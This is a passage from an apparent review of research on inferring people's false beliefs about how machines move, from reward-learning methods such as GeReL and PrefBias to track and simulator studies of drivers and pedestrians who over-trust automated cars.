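Reddy and colleagues tested the method on people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags can stand in nine places, each of which is a separate task. Twelve people, with an average age of 24, practised for 9 to 18 rounds. Each then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

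Seven settings control the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. The program compared 100 random combinations of these settings to find those under which people's unassisted play made the most sense. Game speed mattered far more than the other six, and the best-fitting speed was slower than the real one. Forces are weaker in a slower game, so players were behaving as if they underestimated gravity, and they often hit the ground.

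The researchers assisted each player using a model fitted to the unassisted play of everyone who had come before. When they later fitted a model to that player's own unassisted rounds, they got the same result, which means that the slower game speed was not a quirk of one or two people.

Assisted players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement that they intuitively understood the physics rose from 4.58 to 6.00, although the physics was the same and the program was replacing their commands. Apparently the lander now moved as they expected, and they took this to mean that they understood the physics.

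### Slow hands or a false belief

The fitted model was useful, but that doesn't show that it describes what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues say the results give them confidence in the recovered dynamics, but they acknowledge that they can't compare these with a real person's internal model, because nobody knows it.

Slow reactions would produce much the same behavior as a false belief about how the lander moves. Someone who knew exactly how hard the lander would fall, but couldn't press the buttons in time, would also play as if the game were slower. Unassisted players made 18 actions a minute, while assisted players made 84. Reddy and colleagues mention a related possibility, that people know the real dynamics but can't plan with them quickly enough and so use a simpler version.

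The assistance also cut the lander's average speed by 30 per cent, which would probably help any player. The study compared the assistance only with no assistance. A third condition, with either the same kind of assistance based on the wrong physics or a slowed-down game, would have shown whether the improvement depended on the particular belief that the program recovered.

*I Know What You Meant* (2020) deals with limited ability rather than false belief. People guiding a robot arm may give a poor demonstration because they can't manage a better one. In a user study with three manipulation tasks, a program that deliberately underestimated people's abilities inferred their reward functions more accurately than programs that assumed the demonstrations showed exactly what people wanted or treated the flaws as noise. Someone with a false belief about how the arm moves could give the same poor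 demonstration, and the recording alone may not show which explanation is right.

One could pause Lunar Lander and ask players to mark where the craft will be a second later, to test whether they crash because they misjudge its motion. Marking the right spot and still crashing would suggest slow reactions instead. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because people may use different intuitions when they predict motion and when they control it.

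### Inferring wants and beliefs together

The designer of a household robot usually doesn't know the reward function and asks for feedback in order to find it. Reddy and colleagues therefore first estimate T^H, the user's beliefs about what each action does, on tasks with known rewards. They then use it to interpret behaviour on a task with unknown rewards. In their simulated grid, this recovered accurate rewards from a user with scrambled buttons, while a standard method that assumed the user's beliefs were true did not.

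Estimating both from the same data would be more convenient. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), by Michael Herman and colleagues, introduced an algorithm called SERD that alternates between working out a policy from its current estimates and adjusting those estimates to better fit the recorded behaviour. According to Reddy and colleagues, SERD was designed to learn from fewer demonstrations, not to deal with false beliefs, and although its equations include the demonstrator's beliefs, its algorithm and experiments set them equal to the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues tested their own variant of SERD that let the beliefs differ, and it did better than guessing but much worse than the two-stage method.

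Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimate both from people's ratings of a robot's behaviour. Their method, GeReL, describes what a person wants as a set of weights on features such as "the robot is wet". It describes what the person believes as a set of probabilities for what happens after each action in each situation. In their model, a person imagines the best policy for the robot given these wants and beliefs, then rates a clip by how closely the robot follows it:

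predicted rating = highest rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the imagined policy would choose action a in situation s. Suppose the top rating is 10 and a clip has three steps. If the imagined policy gives each of the robot's actions a probability of 0.9, the predicted rating is 9. If one of those probabilities is 0.1 instead, the predicted rating drops to 4.3.

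The formula scores a robot on its choices, so bad luck after a right choice does not directly lower its score. If real people do mark the robot down for bad luck, GeReL will infer their beliefs incorrectly.

GeReL uses *variational inference* because calculating the exact probability of each combination of wants and beliefs would take too long. This method adjusts a simpler probability distribution until it closely approximates the exact one. In each round, the program draws possible combinations from the simpler distribution and predicts how a person with each combination would rate the clips. It then shifts the distribution towards combinations whose predicted ratings resemble the real ones. It also penalises distance from a *prior*, which represents what the designer thought likely before seeing any ratings.

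Gong and Zhang tested GeReL in a simulated seven-by-seven grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The simulated rater either had up and down reversed or had all four directions wrong. The researchers compared GeReL with their own variant of SERD and with two methods that assume true beliefs: a restricted GeReL and MaxEnt-IRL, a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that received demonstrations instead of ratings.

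| Method | Error in rewards, up and down reversed | Error in rewards, all directions wrong | Error in beliefs, up and down reversed | Error in beliefs, all directions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| SERD variant | 16.43 | 17.62 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Restricted GeReL (assumes true beliefs) | 26.72 | 23.96 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| MaxEnt-IRL (assumes true beliefs) | 23.32 | 28.02 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

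Compared with assuming that people's beliefs are true, GeReL reduced the error in estimates of those beliefs by about nine-tenths, and the SERD variant reduced it by about a third. Errors in the estimated rewards fell less. Even though GeReL estimated the beliefs almost correctly, its reward error was still roughly half that of the methods that ignored them.

When the rater believed up and down were reversed, the methods that assumed true beliefs inferred the opposite of what the rater wanted. A person who wants the robot at the top, but thinks the "down" command moves it up, approves of "down" over most of the grid. So does someone who understands the commands and wants the robot at the bottom. Their ratings differ mainly near the top and bottom, where one person thinks the robot has nearly arrived and the other thinks it has most of the grid to cross. GeReL had to find the right answer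 from these fairly subtle differences, and a program generated the ratings using rules close to GeReL's own assumptions.

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem seems to rule out this sort of inference, but reply that it applies when the learner doesn't know how people turn wants and beliefs into behaviour, whereas GeReL takes this process as given. Their reading of the theorem is fair, but GeReL then depends on whether people really rate clips by the formula. Gong and Zhang also concede that several combinations may still fit the same ratings, that estimating beliefs as well makes this worse, and that the only remedy they know of is to build assumptions into the priors or the measure of error.

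People can also be wrong about the present situation, which neither method allows for. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) adds this uncertainty. Its simulated animal forages at two boxes whose colours give ambiguous hints about whether they contain food. The animal thinks food appears and disappears faster than it really does. At one box, it puts the chance of food appearing at 0.2 per time step when the true figure is 0.15. The program recovers these false beliefs, and how much the animal dislikes walking and pressing buttons, from the colours the animal saw and what it did. The animal knows how the task works and has only the numbers wrong, which is a much milder error than expecting a command to do the opposite of what it does.

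### The robot with the umbrella

Gong and Zhang also tested GeReL on people and, unlike the Lunar Lander study, measured belief directly. In their scenario, a robot fetches coffee from a café and carries it to an office. When it rains, the robot can take an umbrella, but holding one makes it more likely to spill the coffee. Some participants rated a humanoid robot and others a wheeled one, and both robots performed the same seven demonstrations (eight, according to Gong's dissertation).

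The researchers recruited 20 people per robot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped anyone who finished in under three minutes or failed a check in which the robot acted at random, leaving 12 per robot. Before seeing any demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot | p-value |
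|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

People expected the humanoid to spill more, and they cared more about keeping it dry. Gong and Zhang count that expectation as a biased belief because they had made the humanoid less likely to spill. But the researchers chose which robot was steadier, and participants had only the robot's appearance to go on when they answered. The study shows that appearance affects what people expect, but not that people are wrong about real humanoids.

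GeReL then inferred from the ratings that people believed spilling was more likely with the humanoid and cared more about it getting wet, which matched what they had said. The restricted version, which used the researchers' dynamics in place of the participants' beliefs, inferred that people cared *less* about the humanoid getting wet.

Gong and Zhang don't explain the reversal, but one plausible reason is that people who expect the humanoid to spill the coffee will be lukewarm about the umbrella, even if they badly want the robot to stay dry. A program that treats spills as very unlikely can't attribute this reluctance to the coffee, so it infers that they don't much mind the robot getting wet. A designer who relied on that inference would send the humanoid out without an umbrella, against the wishes of the people who gave the ratings.

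This is the best evidence from people that ignoring a belief can reverse an inferred preference, but it is limited. The agreement consists of two comparisons between groups of 12. Each comparison could go either way, so guessing would get both right one time in four. Gong and Zhang fitted each participant separately, so they could have checked whether the people who said they expected more spills were also those for whom GeReL inferred a higher chance of spilling. That would have been a much stronger test, but they report only the difference between the groups.

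In the study, a single direct question revealed the belief about spilling before anyone had rated anything. If a designer already suspects a particular false belief, asking about it is easier than inferring it and probably more reliable. Inference is more useful for beliefs that nobody has thought to ask about, but GeReL can find false beliefs only about events that the designer has included in its model.

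### Preference learning with simulated people

GeReL needs a separate probability for every action in every situation, which is impractical for a machine that moves continuously. In a later chapter of his dissertation, Gong presents PrefBias, which replaces these lists of probabilities with neural networks and the ratings with comparisons between pairs of clips. It scores each clip by adding its rewards to the logarithms of the probabilities that the person would assign to each step. In this model, the person tends to prefer the clip with the higher score. In effect, PrefBias combines an ordinary preference model with the one in *RENEW*, where people pick the clip that looks more realistic.

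The cliff example gives reason to doubt that people judge clips this way. Someone who thinks the ground is slippery watches the robot cross both edge tiles safely, which they would have expected to happen four times in nine. The logarithm of 4/9 is −0.8, so the shortcut scores 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 against 2 for the detour, and the formula predicts they will still prefer the shortcut 96 per cent of the time. But a person with the same belief who looks ahead would call the shortcut a mistake of about 55 points. PrefBias assumes that a false belief makes a clip look a little implausible, but the more serious effect may be that it makes the robot's decision look reckless.

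Gong compared PrefBias with PEBBLE, an established method that learns from people's comparisons and assumes their beliefs are true. A third program, SAC, learned from the true reward function, so its results served as a benchmark for the best performance one could expect. A simulated person with a false belief made all the comparisons that PrefBias and PEBBLE learned from.

In one navigation task, the robot could cross ice well but might get stuck in sand, and the simulated person believed the opposite. PEBBLE at first found the good route over the ice, then switched to the sand as it learned more from the comparisons. PrefBias matched SAC's performance after 800 comparisons, both in this task and in a second one, where PEBBLE took a needless detour around a pit.

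Results on harder tasks were less consistent. Gong added a wind to Lunar Lander that the simulated person didn't know about, and neither method came close to SAC. In two locomotion tasks, a one-legged hopper and a running cheetah, the machines moved a little less reliably than the simulated person believed. PEBBLE barely learned to hop. PrefBias did much better, though its results varied widely between runs. With the cheetah, PrefBias also came closer to SAC than PEBBLE did.

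PrefBias's results depended a good deal on its prior. The method normally starts from the assumption that the person's beliefs are close to the true dynamics, which it estimates from the robot's own experience. When Gong started it from random beliefs instead, its estimates of the belief and the reward were both worse, and so was the robot's behaviour. The usual assumption is reasonable if most users are nearly right, but when someone is badly wrong, it pulls the estimate towards the truth and away from what they believe. The method is therefore probably least reliable for the people whose errors matter most.

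### Beliefs that change

All these methods treat the person's belief as fixed while the program collects its data. Reddy and colleagues defend this assumption for people who have had some practice with a machine but still find it unintuitive. In their questionnaire, unassisted players tended to disagree that they had improved over time, which gives the assumption some support. Gong and Zhang kept the number of demonstrations small so that participants would have little chance to learn from them.

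People's beliefs about a robot can change as they watch it. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) asked observers what they inferred about a robot while it was being trained. Early on, some thought it lacked knowledge or was still learning about its surroundings, but later almost nobody did. A program that pooled their early and late feedback would estimate a belief that nobody held for the whole session.

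Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimate both a person's belief and how it changes. They search for a starting belief and a learning rule that make the person's actions likely. The rule is a neural network that predicts the person's new belief from what they did and what happened next. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers assume that the machine's physics is linear and that the person's reward function is quadratic.

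The method was tested first on simulated learners, because the inferred beliefs could be checked only in simulation. As the program got better at explaining the learners' actions, its estimates of their beliefs improved. Some simulated learners ignored small surprises. In one task, a learner of this kind never formed a fully correct belief, and a robot trying to teach it had to keep intervening.

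In the test with people, participants steered a robot arm around four points on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam. The researchers had programmed the arm to drift in one direction. Twelve people steered without help and provided the data for the learning rule. Ten others steered once without help and once with a robot that altered their commands to teach them about the drift. The drift was different each time. The teaching robot exaggerated it at first, presumably so that people would notice it.

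People's commands were closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them than when they practiced unaided (p = 0.001). This comparison makes it less likely that people had just got used to the webcam. But the teaching robot also moved the arm, so people in the two conditions weren't always steering from the same positions. Tian and colleagues point out that they couldn't measure anyone's internal model, so they used the quality of the commands as a substitute. All 22 participants had technical backgrounds, and each attempt lasted only about a minute.

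Recent work on driving also lets the hidden state change. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) considers an automated car that merges in front of a driver. The driver may slow down at once, and may also drive more aggressively in later encounters. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) separates a driver's short-term strategy from a slowly changing belief about how the automated car behaves. The car considers both when planning a lane change, partly so that drivers don't learn to exploit its caution. *AToM* (2025) repeatedly corrects its estimate of a person's internal model from how the person moves. It deals with people who share a space with a robot and at first keep well away from it because they don't understand how it behaves.

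In these studies, "belief" often means a number that helps predict what someone will do next. *AToM* acknowledges this and notes that a true model of the human doesn't exist. Such a number may be enough for a car that only needs to predict whether a driver will yield. But a designer who wants to correct a false belief, or separate it from a preference, needs the number to correspond to something the driver expects.

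### Checking an inferred belief

*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) examines the assumption behind all these methods, that hidden mental states cause behaviour and that an observer can infer those states from the behaviour. The paper notes that if the behaviour and its context contain everything a robot needs, understanding people becomes "a data availability problem". Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a good reason to doubt that more data would be enough.

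Accurately predicting what people do doesn't establish what they believe, either. *MILE* (2025) presents a model of when people step in to correct a robot, and in a study with a real robot, the model predicted interventions better than two other methods. Before people began, the researchers showed them three runs of the robot's initial policy so that they would know what it could do. This sensible precaution reduces false beliefs at the start instead of inferring them afterwards. The model's success is evidence that it captures when people intervene, but several different beliefs could lead someone to intervene at the same moment.

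Much of the newest work on inferring beliefs concerns where things are, which is easier to infer than what people believe about how things move. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, estimate what a teammate believes about the state of a household as people and robots move around it. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) detects that someone is wrong about where an apple is, and stays silent until the mistake stops them from finding it. A robot can often infer such a belief from what the person has and hasn't seen, then compare it with the object's actual location. It has no comparable way to find out how slippery someone thinks the floor is.

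Researchers could test these methods on the public data from the Elfie experiment, where participants' beliefs about dynamics are at least partly known. They could give a program the routes and corrections but not the messages, and see whether it can identify who had read that the edge was safe. They could also compare its estimates with each participant's own rating of the danger. If the program did no better than guessing, there would be little reason to trust its estimates of subtler beliefs that people already hold.

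## Tests with drivers and pedestrians who expect the wrong thing

A driver who wrongly expects a car to brake for obstacles comes to no harm until an obstacle appears. In the experiments below, researchers therefore let people form an expectation about an automated car, then stage an event in which the car behaves differently and record what the people do. Late braking, narrow gaps and collisions measure danger directly but belief less directly, because a driver may also hit the obstacle through inattention.

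### Drivers who watched an obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten, Gustavsson and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on driving automation, in three experiments on a test track. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered, accelerated and braked by itself while following another car at about 70 km/h. It drove almost faultlessly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved around a car-shaped balloon or a full garbage bag in the lane, about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it. The object had also been briefly visible on a bend 14 seconds ahead.

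At 70 km/h, a car travels 58 metres in three seconds. The Volvo would need about 24 metres to stop on a dry road, so a driver who relied on the brakes had to press them within about 1.8 seconds. Drivers who waited to see whether the car would react used up most of that time.

In the first experiment, 30 drivers heard that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. This time the car did brake for the balloon. Only six drivers steered away, and only one of them acted before the car did. Sixteen neither intervened nor felt an impulse to, most often because they trusted the car. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the balloon appeared. The car coped as these drivers expected, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if it hadn't.

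In the other two experiments the car did not brake for the object, and the researchers tried to keep drivers attentive. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their duty to supervise it, and a dashboard message reminded them if they looked away for too long. The 60 people in the third took a half-hour class, most of them at least a day beforehand. The class included videos and explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of the 60 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

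| Experiment | Object | Reminders | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Garbage bag | Eyes on the road | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Garbage bag | Eyes on the road | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Balloon car | Eyes on the road | 3 of 15 |
| Third | Garbage bag | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Balloon car | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 per cent. Nine of the 30 drivers who received hand reminders crashed, compared with seven of the other 30 in the same experiment. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel leading up to the crash. The sample is too small to show that hand reminders are useless, because the results are compatible with anything from a reduction in the crash rate of about 16 percentage points to an increase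 of 29.

One driver in the second experiment was about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. Of the 16 who crashed in the third, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed in these two experiments rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for drivers who avoided the object.

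### Wrong prediction or inattention

A driver may hit an object because they aren't looking, aren't ready to steer, or expect the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues used reminders to remove the first two causes, and they attribute the remaining crashes mainly to the third.

The reminders made drivers watch the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the object, drivers looked ahead 76 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 93 per cent in the later two. All five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment were looking ahead for the whole of the last five seconds, which is the clearest evidence that watching the road is not enough to prevent a collision.

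The third experiment is less clear, because some of the drivers who crashed may have been looking away when the car in front swerved. Of the 16 who crashed, 38 per cent (about six) looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent (about three) of the 44 who did not crash. A difference that large would seldom arise by chance.

A false belief could also explain why the drivers looked away. In *Great expectations*, Engström, Bärgman and colleagues describe driving as a process in which the brain constantly tries to reduce its prediction errors. A driver whose predictions keep coming true has little reason to check the road. On this account, the belief that the car will cope causes both the glance away and the failure to steer. The track experiments are consistent with this but don't test it.

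Drivers can also look straight at an object without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Six of the drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they hadn't noticed the object until the car in front swerved, and a seventh was unsure. All seven had been looking towards it on the bend. Victor and colleagues think drivers more likely noticed the object but predicted wrongly, though they say this still needs testing.

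The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because drivers gave them after the event. A driver who has just hit a bag without steering can easily explain it by saying they trusted the car, and one who has just grabbed the wheel is unlikely to report complete trust. Stopping some drivers just before the object and asking what they expected the car to do would have been more informative.

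Some drivers may have correctly predicted that the car would crash and still not steered, in which case they had no false belief about how it moves. Two of the five who hit the bag of rubbish in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some people remarked that a collision in a controlled test was probably harmless. In the third experiment, three of those who crashed said they had realised early that they had to act.

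Nobody drove the same route manually, so the study can't show how many people would have hit the object in an ordinary car. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* makes this comparison, though with different hazards. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. In three events where a hazard developed, drivers using the automation began to respond significantly later than manual drivers and left less time before a potential collision. Most manual drivers acted in anticipation of the hazard. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expectation either, because hands-off drivers also have to return their hands to the wheel.

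Victor and colleagues' experiments provide good evidence for their main conclusion, that a driver can watch the road with hands on the wheel and still fail to act. Given their results, a false belief about the car is also the best explanation for many of the crashes. The experiments do not establish that false beliefs caused all 21 crashes, partly because the researchers never randomly assigned drivers to different expectations.

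### How descriptions and experience change a driver's internal model

The drivers in the third experiment had been told the car would not detect objects on the road, yet about a quarter of them hit one. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of smooth driving can override what people learned in a class.

Earlier in the second experiment, halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane. The researchers intended this as a first failure that might make drivers more careful. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and after 8 to 18 seconds the car steered back by itself. For those six, the event may have reinforced the false impression that the car corrects its own mistakes if left alone.

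Drivers can also generalise too far from what a system does well. In a 2012 simulator experiment by Itoh, some drivers wrongly expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a vehicle that had already stopped. According to Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Itoh suggested that drivers expected this because they had repeatedly seen the system respond correctly to vehicles that were slowing to a stop.

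Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied how descriptions of a system combine with experience of using it. They divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of the same adaptive cruise control. One description was correct, one was incomplete and idealised because it left out the problems that would occur, and one was incorrect because it warned of additional problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports the experiment in more detail.

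As people used the system, every group's mental model moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Trust grew steadily among people given the correct description and among those warned of non-existent problems, though the latter started from a lower level. But it kept falling among people given the idealised description, because the system failed in ways they had not expected. The correctly informed group met the same failures without losing trust.

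To measure how alert drivers were, the researchers gave them a visual task to do while driving, which a driver who expects trouble should put aside. Correctly informed drivers put it aside when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had experienced the problem once. This delay is dangerous because on a real road the first encounter might injure somebody.

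By the second drive, people had begun to forget the warnings about problems that never occurred, and they were less alert in the situations concerned. Forgetting was reasonable in this simulator, where the problems didn't exist, but drivers also forget warnings that are true. In a second study by Beggiato, 15 people new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove a car with the system ten times over the same real route within two months. Learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours at the wheel. Yet limitations that the drivers had read about but never experienced tended to disappear from their understanding of the system.

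People can therefore lose correct beliefs about rare problems as they gain experience. A driver may know when they buy a car that it won't brake for a parked lorry, but lose that knowledge by the time they need it. This differs from Rich and Gureckis's learning traps, which begin with a false belief that people never test, because the driver's belief starts out true and fades when nothing confirms it.

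Drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control improved with experience in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, but the drivers experienced the failure in question during the study.

Researchers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, trained people with varying experience of adaptive cruise control so that they had either a strong or a weak mental model of it. They then tested both groups in a driving simulator, including in edge cases, which are unusual situations at or beyond the limits of what the system can handle. *The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies* reports that drivers with strong models generally responded sooner in those cases.

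In *Advanced vehicle technology*, a related paper on 78 drivers in a high-fidelity simulator, drivers with more accurate mental models of the system looked at the road ahead more often early in the drive, even when nothing was wrong. This suggests that a better model might help by making drivers more attentive, and that a false belief can cause a crash through inattention. If so, the effects of inattention and false belief are harder to separate, and forcing everyone to watch the road will hide part of the false belief's effect.

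Besides correcting people's predictions about braking, training that produces a strong mental model may also show them where the controls are and remind them that they are responsible, and either could make them respond faster. So the comparison between strong and weak models is better evidence that good training helps than that any particular false belief does harm.

### The same car described in two ways

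Russell and colleagues varied what drivers were told separately from what the car could do. They modified an Infiniti to give its steering assistance two levels. At the high level, the car stayed in the middle of its lane and steered through most bends. At the low level, it wandered between the lane markings and couldn't follow bends without help.

Before driving, 96 people received one of two descriptions of a car's steering feature. One called it "lane keeping" and said they would probably need to intervene. The other called it "lane centering" and said they might need to intervene in rare circumstances. Half of each group got a car that matched the description, and half got the other car. They all drove 36 miles on public roads and then at 40 mph on a test track, where they at times texted or watched a video.

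On the public road, people who had been told about "lane centering" were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whichever version of the car they had. Some of them were driving hands-off in a car that couldn't steer itself through a bend. Because the researchers varied the description separately from the car, this difference can't be due to how well the car steered. The descriptions differed in several sentences as well as in the feature's name, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the name alone. Surveys on names such as Autopilot isolate the name better, but they don't measure how people drive.

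On the seventh run along the test track, each driver faced one of two unexpected events. For half the drivers, a safety driver in the back seat used a concealed second steering wheel to steer the car over the edge of its lane. For the others, the car in front swerved aside, revealing a vehicle that had braked from 40 to 20 mph. The time it took to resolve the event did not differ significantly between the two descriptions or between the two versions of the car. In 13 cases, the driver had still not reacted after six seconds, and an experimenter intervened.

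The test was not well suited to detecting harm from the high expectations, so its results don't show that they were harmless. Both descriptions concerned steering, but one of the two surprises called for braking. The researchers stopped timing that event when either the driver released the brake pedal or the cruise control had matched the speed of the slower vehicle, so a driver who did nothing could be recorded as having resolved it. Several attentive drivers left the braking to the car and told the researchers that they had wanted to "see what the car would do". Their cruise control was able to slow down in time, but the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study waited in much the same way for a car that wouldn't brake.

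The surprise also led drivers in every group to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before. Their reported trust didn't change significantly.

Russell and colleagues summarise a simulator experiment in which Bliss and Acton (2003) told drivers how reliable a collision alarm was, then gave them one that was accurate 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the time. Drivers with the 50 per cent alarm collided with approaching vehicles less often than those with the perfect one. They checked their mirrors more deliberately before swerving, although they also responded to fewer alarms. Apparently, drivers who expected a perfect alarm relied on it instead of checking the road themselves. But the groups differed in how accurate the alarm was as well as in what they were told, so the difference in collisions can't be attributed to the description alone.

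These results suggest another reason why the class in the Volvo experiments did not fully work. The drivers learned that they had to supervise the car, but the study's stated purpose was to evaluate their experience of *autonomous driving*. Drivers in the third experiment who ignored the reminders could also see a message containing the word "Autopilot". People who hear two descriptions of a car may believe the more flattering one, particularly if it has seemed true for half an hour.

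### Pedestrians who rely on a car's signal

Pedestrians usually use a car's speed and distance, and perhaps a glance at the driver, to judge whether it will stop. Some designers propose adding an external display to automated cars to show when the car is giving way. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested what happens when people learn to rely on such a display and it is then wrong.

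Sixty people each made 50 crossing decisions in a virtual-reality room whose walls showed a street with an approaching automated car. In some of the trials where the car gave way, its display lit up. For one group this happened a second before the car began to slow down, and for the other a second after. People in the first group stepped out earlier, which suggests that they were acting on the display before they could see any braking. In two trials the display lit up but the car kept going. The first time this happened, about a third of the participants walked onto the road.

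The pedestrians held a simple false belief about how the car moves, namely that it will stop whenever its display is lit. They had good grounds for this belief, because it had been true every time until the display failed. They became less trusting after the failure, but a pedestrian on a real street might be hit the first time the display fails.

However, experience alone would hardly justify stepping out because the display lit up. If a pedestrian has seen the display light up 20 times and the car has stopped every time, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never yet happened, puts the chance of a failure next time at 1 in 22. Nobody would knowingly accept that risk to save a few seconds, so the participants must have either thought the display far more reliable than they had evidence for or felt safe because the car was virtual.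 The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also counts stepping onto the road, and some people who do that on a real street would see the car still coming and step back.

A pedestrian who looks carefully at the car sees the lit display, and is then more likely to make the mistake than one who ignores the display and watches the car's speed. Looking at the car can therefore mislead a pedestrian, whereas in studies of drivers, researchers have to show that people were looking at the danger and still misjudged it.

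### Whether simulators understate or overstate the danger

Experiments probably exaggerate the danger. Participants know they can't get hurt in a simulator. Even on Victor and colleagues' track, where the car and the forces on it were real, a backup safety driver rode along and the obstacles were a balloon and a bag. People may wait longer for a car to act when they know waiting is safe. Simulators also leave out information that helps people on real roads, such as the forces that Xu's drivers relied on to change lanes.

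Other features make experiments look safer than ordinary driving. Participants know that someone is observing them, and many suspect that something will happen. Researchers often train them just before the drive or forbid them to use a phone. Half an hour of flawless automation was enough to mislead some people on the track, and an owner may experience months of it. New owners are also less prepared than many participants. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, researchers followed people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. They tested the owners' knowledge six times over six months and asked them every week whether the system had confused them. The owners' knowledge generally improved, but they still knew less than people who had received in-depth training.

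Researchers can make simulator tests less artificial by basing them on real drives. For *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, they drove cars with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot along a winding country road and recorded the cars' paths and warnings. They used these recordings to program a simulator in which the automation steers into the oncoming lane. This makes the failure realistic, but it can't make participants afraid of the oncoming cars.

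Russell and colleagues mention early simulator studies in which 40 per cent of drivers failed to intervene in time when adaptive cruise control broke down. The 28 per cent on the Volvo track is lower, but the two figures come from different failures, cars and decades, so the gap between them isn't a measure of how much simulators distort results. To measure that, researchers would have to stage the same event in a simulator and on a track, with similar drivers.

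The percentages give the chance of a collision once the critical event has occurred, so the crash rate also depends on how often such events occur. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39.1 million kilometres driven in passenger cars. Suppose, as an invented figure, that drivers meet one obstacle the automation can't handle per million kilometres. If 28 per cent of drivers fail to avoid it, there will be a collision every 3.6 million kilometres, about eleven times as often as a severe crash in Sweden. Many of those collisions would be minor, and the automation may prevent other crashes. But even if drivers were ten times as likely to hit the obstacle on the track as on the road, these collisions alone would happen about as often as severe crashes do now.

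## Surveys of users and investigations of accidents

Researchers on a test track decide who drives and what goes wrong, so their experiments can't establish how many owners hold false beliefs about their own cars or whether such beliefs have killed anyone. Surveys provide evidence on the first question, and accident investigations on the second.

### What owners know about their cars' limits

For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Vehicle Owners’ Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2018), University of Iowa researchers wrote to 10,000 registered owners of recent cars with at least three assistance technologies as standard. About one in seven replied. The analysis covers 1,212 of them, and roughly 500 answered questions on each technology. Only 21 per cent of owners with blind-spot monitoring knew that it can't detect vehicles passing at very high speed.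 A third of those with automatic emergency braking didn't realise that dirt, ice or snow can block its cameras or sensors.

The 79 per cent figure for blind-spot monitoring includes people who said they were unsure of its limits, so not everyone counted held a false belief. The difference matters for safety because a driver who knows that they don't know can still look over their shoulder. Some of the other errors were plainly false beliefs about dynamics. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Study Finds Drivers ‘Misusing’ and ‘Misunderstanding’ ADAS Technology* reports that 40 per cent of owners did not understand the limits of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and often confused the two, although only the second applies the brakes.

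Thirty per cent of owners with blind-spot monitoring said they at least sometimes changed lanes without checking the blind spot themselves. A quarter of those with rear cross-traffic alert, which warns of vehicles approaching from the side, said they at least sometimes backed up without looking over their shoulder. These percentages don't show whether the people who skipped the checks were the ones who misunderstood the systems. The respondents were also older and wealthier than drivers in general.

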